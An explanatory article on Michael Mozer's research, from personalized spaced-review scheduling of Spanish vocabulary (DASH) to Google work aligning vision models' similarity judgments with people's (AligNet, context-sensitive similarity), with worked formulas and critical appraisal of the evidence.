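Robert Lindsey, then Mozer's doctoral student, led an experiment in a real course, where students meet new material every week, hear some of it again in class and have little time for review. Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review*. The participants were 179 eighth graders at a middle school in suburban Denver, all taking Spanish with the same teacher. Mozer told CU Connections that there were 300 students, but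 the gain he gave, nearly 17% after a month, matches the result of the experiment with 179.

The students used a flashcard website, the Colorado Optimized Language Tutor, in class three times a week for 20 to 30 minutes per session. It showed a word or phrase in English, and the student typed the Spanish and then saw the correct answer. The course covered ten chapters, with 409 words and phrases that the team grouped into 221 items. In each session, students practiced the current chapter until they had translated every item correctly, then moved on to review.

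The software alternated among three schedulers to choose what students reviewed. For each student, the team randomly assigned a third of the items in every chapter to each scheduler, so every student experienced all three methods with the same teacher and the same amount of review for each, about eight trials per item. The massed scheduler selected items from the current chapter, as the students had done when their previous software let them choose. The generic spaced scheduler selected items from the previous chapter, which gave a gap of about a week. The personalized scheduler could select any item from the chapters covered so far.

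To make that choice, the personalized scheduler needed to know how well each student remembered each item, and it had very little evidence. A student might have practiced a word only twice, getting it wrong 15 days ago and right 9 days ago. Lindsey and his co-authors therefore built a model, DASH (difficulty, ability and study history), that also learns from the other students and the other words. It estimates the chance of recall as

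logistic(*a* − *d* + Σ [φ log(1 + *c*) − ψ log(1 + *n*)])

where *a* is the student's ability, *d* is the item's difficulty, and *n* and *c* are the numbers of attempts and correct answers within a period of time. The sum covers five periods: the past hour, day, week and month, and the whole course. Each period has its own weights, φ and ψ, which the model learns from the data. For the word in the example, the first three periods are empty, and the last two each contain two attempts and one correct answer. The logistic function is the one that keeps the activity of a neural network's units between 0 and 1. If the terms in the parentheses add up to 0, the chance of recall is 50%, and if they add up to −0.7, it is about 33%.

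The personalized scheduler picked the item whose estimated chance of recall was closest to a fixed level, so that students reviewed words they were about to forget. In earlier simulations, Lindsey, Mozer and a colleague had found that a schedule using a level of 33% did almost as well as the best possible schedule.

The students took one exam at the end of the semester and another 28 days later, each covering half of the items. On the first exam, they remembered 12.4% more of the items from personalized review than of those from massed review, and 8.3% more than of those from generic spacing. On the second, the advantages had grown to 16.5% and 10.0%. These gains are relative, so on the second exam a student who remembered 50 items after massed review would remember about 58 after personalized review. Most of the benefit was in the early chapters, which students had had the most time to forget.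 The effect is more impressive because review took only about half an hour a week, roughly a tenth of the time the students spent on the course.

Spacing slightly lowered scores in the short term. On seven of the weekly chapter quizzes, students scored 89.4% on items from the massed scheduler, 88.1% on items from the personalized one and 87.2% on items from the generic one. This fits Mozer's comment to CU Connections that the usual advice against cramming is wrong for a student who only wants to do well on the next exam. It also helps explain why students cram when teachers grade them chapter by chapter. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Students Remember More With Personalized Review, Even After Classes End*, Lindsey said that students are surprisingly resistant to review because they think their job is to learn the week's new material. The Spanish teacher reorganized the next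 semester's lessons around cumulative exams.

### How much of the gain came from personalization

The experiment did not separate personalization from wider spacing. The average time between reviews of an item was 4.7 days with the personalized scheduler, 1.7 days with the generic one and about three hours with the massed one. The personalized scheduler also returned to chapters from much earlier in the semester, which the generic one never did. A scheduler that picked old items at random might have produced some of the same benefit. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged the problem but thought random review was unlikely to help, because it would take time from newer material and could cover only a small fraction of the old. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The 16.5% gain is good evidence that the personalized scheduler as a whole helped, but the 10.0% gain is weaker evidence that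 tailoring review to each student did.

DASH's predictions have better support. The team tested them on nearly 600,000 practice trials, always predicting later answers from earlier ones. DASH beat a standard testing model that includes ability and difficulty but ignores the timing of study, and a memory model that includes timing but does not estimate each student's ability and each item's difficulty in the same way. Versions of DASH that represented study history more as MCM does, or as the rival memory model does, performed about as well as the original. For choosing flashcards, then, tracking forgetting over several periods of time mattered more than the exact theory of memory.

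The experiment covered one course with one teacher, and tested only vocabulary and short phrases. Lindsey and his co-authors argued that the method should also work for concepts and skills if a course can be broken into small pieces of knowledge, but essay writing is harder to break up this way than Spanish vocabulary. *Probabilistic Models of Student Learning and Forgetting* (Lindsey, 2014), a doctoral thesis that Mozer directed, added two more semester-long experiments with middle school students and reported substantial gains in retention across the three. The added experiments make it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but they came from the same group. Mozer later began a project with Quizlet, a flashcard app with millions of users, to predict how fast each user forgets and schedule study accordingly.

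### Ratings, temptation and textbooks

Mozer and Pashler also used models of the mind to correct people's judgments. People cannot rate things on an absolute scale, so they compare each one with what they have seen recently. A teacher's grade for an essay may depend partly on the essays that came just before it. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, treated this influence as regular enough to remove, and used the sequence of ratings to infer the impression behind each one. They tested the method on judgments of length, for which they knew the right answers, and it reduced people's error by more than 20%. It is harder to know how well the correction works for opinions of films or essays, which have no right answer.

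In a project on temptation, Mozer's student Shruthi Sukumar built a video game in which players could wait in a long, frustrating queue for a large reward or switch to a short one for a smaller reward. Waiting earned more, but players often gave up on the long queue. After a few minutes of play, the software built a model of the player and used it to work out which small rewards along the way would maximize that player's expected earnings. Mozer compared these rewards to offering a dieter a healthy snack at the moment of temptation.

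Flashcards and games record students' responses, but much of a student's learning happens while reading, when there are no answers to score. Mozer therefore began working with OpenStax, which publishes free textbooks, to collect data from students as they read. The digital books record how long a student spends on each page and which sentences the student highlights. Mozer hoped to use this behavior to detect difficulties before a student fails a test. One promising sign came from Sidney D'Mello, a colleague at Boulder, who had found that when students' minds wander, the time they spend on a passage no longer depends on its difficulty.

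## Google: training vision models to judge similarity as people do

Mozer moved to Google after about 30 years as a professor, apparently in about 2018 or 2019. According to the undated biography *michael mozer*, he joined Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups, as a research scientist in Mountain View, California. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. A paper from April 2026 lists Mozer there.

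The University of Colorado Boulder's pages give Mozer different titles. *Mike Mozer* lists him as a research professor also affiliated with Google Brain, so it probably predates the merger. *Mozer, Michael C* lists him as an emeritus professor, which is more likely to be current.

### The case for human-centric AI

Mozer uses the term "human-centric AI" both for machine learning that draws on human cognition and for software that enhances human abilities. The flashcard scheduler was an example of the second, while the vision research at Google mostly uses findings about people to design AI.

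In a 2018 research statement, Mozer argued that psychology can guide AI design at a level between computational theory and neuroscience. Computational theory specifies the problem a system must solve but leaves open many ways to solve it. Neuroscience describes cells and circuits, often in more detail than an engineer can use. Psychology describes what people notice, remember and confuse, and an engineer can build some of that into a network without copying the brain. For example, according to the University of Colorado Boulder, Mozer proposed recurrent neural networks based on properties of human long-term memory. Recurrent networks carry information from one step of a sequence to the next.

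Some human traits are not worth copying, however. People mix up letters from neighboring words, as MORSEL did, which would be a flaw in a machine that reads. Researchers therefore have to show, case by case, that copying a human trait makes a machine better.

### Predicting which birds look alike

A vision network trained to name objects represents each image as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Researchers can compare embeddings to measure how similarly the network represents two images, but the results often differ from people's judgments. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, tried to correct this without retraining the network. They thought more human-like representations might be useful for more tasks, because human vision copes with small changes to an image that can make a network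 fail. They also thought a network that matched people closely could stand in for them in experiments, for instance to find the best way to train people in a visual skill.

Attarian and her co-authors used judgments of 208 photographs of birds from 16 species. In the basic task, a person saw one bird and chose which of two others was more similar to it. They preferred such comparisons to ratings on a scale because ratings depend partly on what a person has just seen, the problem Mozer and Pashler had tried to correct in Boulder. The data set contained 112,784 comparisons.

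The similarity of a query *q* and another image *r* is

*s* = *z*_qᵀ *W* *z*_r

where each *z* is an image's list of 4,096 numbers and *W* is a table of weights, one for every pairing of a number in the first list with a number in the second. The model turns the difference between the two similarities into a probability of choosing each image. If *W* leaves the lists unchanged, the formula just multiplies matching numbers and adds up the products. That baseline predicted 67.8% of people's choices, where guessing would get 50%.

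An earlier method by Joshua Peterson and colleagues gave each number in the list its own weight, and reached 78.0% on the same birds. This is too restrictive because a feature such as a yellow breast may be spread over hundreds of numbers, so changing one weight can't emphasize it. Attarian and colleagues let *W* combine the numbers freely, and their best model predicted 90.3% of choices. It had about 185 adjustable weights for every training comparison. A model with so many weights would normally memorize its examples, but accuracy on new comparisons did not fall as they added weights.

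The best model also allowed similarity to depend on direction. People might judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea, because they think of political leadership in the first case and size in the second. Suppose image A has the list (1, 0), image B has (0, 1), and *W* has 0.8 in its upper right corner and 0.2 in its lower left. The similarity is then 0.8 when A is the query and 0.2 when B is. Attarian and her co-authors found that allowing this asymmetry improved the predictions. However, the same change also let some combinations of features count against similarity, which the symmetric model did not permit, so the improvement may not be due to asymmetry alone.

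Accuracy dropped on photographs that had not appeared in training, and every photograph showed a bird. The experiment showed that the network already contained the information needed to predict human judgments, but it did not show that one correction would work for all kinds of objects.

### AligNet

AligNet addressed that wider problem. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues argued that vision models handle close distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, much better than broad ones. The models often miss connections between things that look different, such as dogs and fish, which are both animals. One standard model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colors, textures or backgrounds.

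The main test was the odd-one-out task, in which a person or model picks which of three images fits least with the others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives examples. With a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and models both choose the cake. With a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most of the models choose the cat because of superficial features such as the background.

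Psychologists had already collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments from 12,340 people for a data set called THINGS. But the judgments covered only 1,854 images, and a large model fine-tuned on so few would overfit and lose many of its other skills. The team solved this problem in three steps.

First, they built a teacher. They took SigLIP-So400m, a model trained on images paired with text, and left its own weights alone. They trained only an added layer that converts each embedding *x* into *Wx* + *b*, with a penalty that discouraged large changes to the original relationships between images. To choose an odd one out, the teacher compares all three pairs and converts their similarities into probabilities:

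P(*a* and *b* are the closest pair) = exp(*s*_ab) / [exp(*s*_ab) + exp(*s*_ac) + exp(*s*_bc)]

Suppose the similarity is 2 for the fox and cat, 1 for the fox and starfish, and 0 for the cat and starfish. The starfish then has a 67% probability of being the odd one out, the cat 24% and the fox 9%. The team trained the teacher to match estimates of how people's choices would divide on each triplet, instead of a single person's choice. These estimates preserved information about which triplets people find ambiguous. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the 66.7% that the team took as the limit set by disagreement among people.

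Second, the team used the teacher to generate new judgments. They ran about 1.3 million photographs from the standard ImageNet collection through the teacher and sorted them into 500 clusters. They drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each triplet. These simulated judgments make up the AligNet data set.

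Third, they fine-tuned other vision models, the students, on AligNet. Training reduced

Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each of the three choices and *q* is the student's. If the teacher's probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% and the student's are 40%, 40% and 20%, the sum is 0.15. It falls to zero only when all three match. Another penalty kept the students' weights near their original values. Because AligNet contains so many different images, the team could adjust all of a student's weights without the overfitting that THINGS would have caused.

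Mozer had a supporting role in this work. In the contribution list of the preprint of the same title, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) credit him with methodology, validation, resources, supervision, and reviewing and editing the text. Lukas Muttenthaler, a researcher at Google DeepMind and the Technical University of Berlin, initiated and led the project. Klaus Greff helped lead it, Andrew Lampinen had a major role in supervising it, and Frieda Born led the collection of new human judgments.

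### What the fine-tuned models gained

The new judgments came from 473 people and formed a test called Levels, which measures broad and fine distinctions separately. Its triplets showed images from three different categories, three images from one category, or two from one category and one from another.

| Triplet | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
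| Three members of one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

Accuracy improved most on broad distinctions, as the team had predicted. The models' scores there exceed the agreement among people, but the scoring rewards predicting the typical answer, which the models had been trained to do. The scores therefore don't show that the models judge similarity better than people do. Five people answered each triplet, and the team scored a model against the majority answer and each person against the majority of the other four. When people split three to two, a model that sides with the three gets full credit, while the two dissenters count as wrong.

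After fine-tuning, the models also became more uncertain about triplets that took people longer to judge, although the correlations were no higher than about 0.5. The team also tested two general-purpose Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did about as well as the better vision models had before fine-tuning, but clearly worse than the fine-tuned ones. Google has since replaced both, and newer models may do better.

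To test whether agreement with people made the models worse at other tasks, the team froze each model's representations and trained a simple classifier on top of them. With only one labeled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set and fell slightly in the other eight. The largest gain was a 2.7-fold increase in accuracy at recognizing pet breeds. The fine-tuned models also did better when the training and test images came from different subgroups of a category. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that people recognize but models often get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, which is comparable to methods designed specifically for such images. These results are the project's best evidence for Mozer's 2018 argument, because nobody trained the models on these tasks.

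Muttenthaler and colleagues also used the results to answer critics who, since the 1980s, have argued that neural networks lack essential ingredients of human intelligence. Some of these critics have said that the networks cannot organize knowledge into hierarchies of concepts. In the fine-tuned models, images of the same kind of animal moved closer together, different kinds of animals moved somewhat closer, and animals moved away from vehicles or furniture. The team argued from this that a network can acquire a hierarchy without having one built into its structure or being explicitly trained on it.

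The reply refutes the claim that neural networks cannot represent a hierarchy at all, but it is weaker against the claim that they do not learn one unaided. The team agrees that standard training falls short, and their procedure supplied much of the missing structure. Human judgments shaped the teacher model, and the clusters ensured that most triplets contained two related images and an unrelated one. Models that agree with people about categories may also still differ from them at earlier stages of vision. *MAME* (2026) reports that people and models matched well on high-level image features, but its results suggest that they process low-level features differently.

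### Adding context

AligNet gives every image a fixed representation, so the similarity it computes between two images never changes, but people's judgments of similarity depend on what else they are looking at. Muttenthaler and his co-authors listed this as a limitation, and *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) addresses it with a model that takes context into account. Mozer is the last author, and the co-authors include Muttenthaler, Lampinen and Roads. Mozer's earlier work on ratings had tried to remove the influence of context from human judgments, whereas this model is meant to predict it.

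Their example is a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. The canoe and the cart are both vehicles, so a model without context chooses the dog as the odd one out. When people see the three alongside a picture of a deer, they choose the canoe, because the deer draws attention to the animals.

The model computes the similarity of images *i* and *j* as

*s* = *x*ᵢᵀ *A*_c *x*ⱼ

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the two embeddings and *A*_c is a table of weights that depends on the context image, *c*. A small added network produces *A*_c from the embedding of the context image.

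A simplified version with two made-up features, animal and vehicle, shows the effect. Let the dog be (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the horse cart (0.6, 0.8). Without context, both features have a weight of 1. The cart's similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. Suppose the deer raises the animal weight to 1.5 and lowers the vehicle weight to 0.5. The cart's similarity to the dog becomes 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and its similarity to the canoe becomes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The canoe is now the odd one out.

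The team tested this on three vision models, each with and without AligNet fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained a version with a fixed adjustment that ignored the context image.

| Vision model | No adjustment | Fixed adjustment | Context included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
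| ViT classifier | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT classifier with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Born and colleagues describe the gain from context as up to 15%. This figure is relative, as a rise from 59.8% to 68.7% is about nine percentage points. For two of the models without AligNet, the relative gain was about 17%. AligNet made less difference once the model included context, adding about 13 percentage points for the ViT classifier, three for DINOv2 and almost nothing for SigLIP.

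The way the team built the test may have exaggerated the benefit. People in the original experiment saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it; they never chose an odd one out. The team turned each trial into six triplets, each pairing the two chosen images with a rejected one, and used the central image as the context. The correct answer was thus always an image that someone had judged less like the context than the other two.

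A model could get many of these right by rejecting the image least like the context, without changing how it compares the other two. The formula allows this shortcut because, if *A*_c stores only the context image, the similarity of two images becomes the product of each one's similarity to the context. Born and her co-authors acknowledged that their construction assumes the two chosen images resemble each other, which the original task did not require. A better test would be a new experiment in which people choose the odd one out directly, with different context images for the same triplet. The formula also makes similarity the same in both directions, so it leaves out the asymmetry that Mozer had found with the birds.

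### Other work at Google

Mozer has also worked on unlearning, removing the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. *Redirection for Erasing Memory* (May 2025) proposes steering the influence of corrupted data into separate units that engineers can then remove. *From Dormant to Deleted*, from the same month, addresses the problem that apparently deleted information can return with further training. It proposes changing the weights enough to make recovery harder.

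*Catch Your Breath* (October 2025) applies adaptive computation to a language model, training it to take extra processing steps before producing a difficult word instead of using the same amount of computation for every word. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (September 2025) separates the content of a word from its position in a text, as MORSEL had also done in reading.

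### What alignment means here

In AI safety, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that people intend. Representational alignment is much narrower. The odd-one-out task measures how a model groups images, such as whether it agrees with people that a starfish is unlike a fox and a cat. Even a perfect score would not show that a system has acceptable goals.

Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that the work bears on the larger problem of understanding why models fail and how to prevent it, which matters because companies already use AI in settings where mistakes raise safety concerns. They also suggest that matching human knowledge at several levels, from breeds of dog to living things in general, could help with language models, though this is still a hypothesis. Lampinen and Greff call the work a step towards more trustworthy systems, and the better results on unfamiliar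 images support the claim about reliability.

Born and colleagues point to a more direct connection through autoraters, models that developers increasingly use in place of people to judge things such as another AI system's output. If an autorater's judgments differ systematically from people's, a model trained on them can learn the same differences. Better models of human judgment could reduce that risk, though judging whether an answer is honest or harmful is very different from comparing photographs.

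AligNet mostly treats people as interchangeable, but similarity judgments may vary between individuals and cultures, which leaves open whose judgments a model should match. Muttenthaler and his co-authors add that human judgment is full of flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable.

Mozer's own published account of his research interests, on the University of Colorado Boulder site, does not discuss AI risk or governance.
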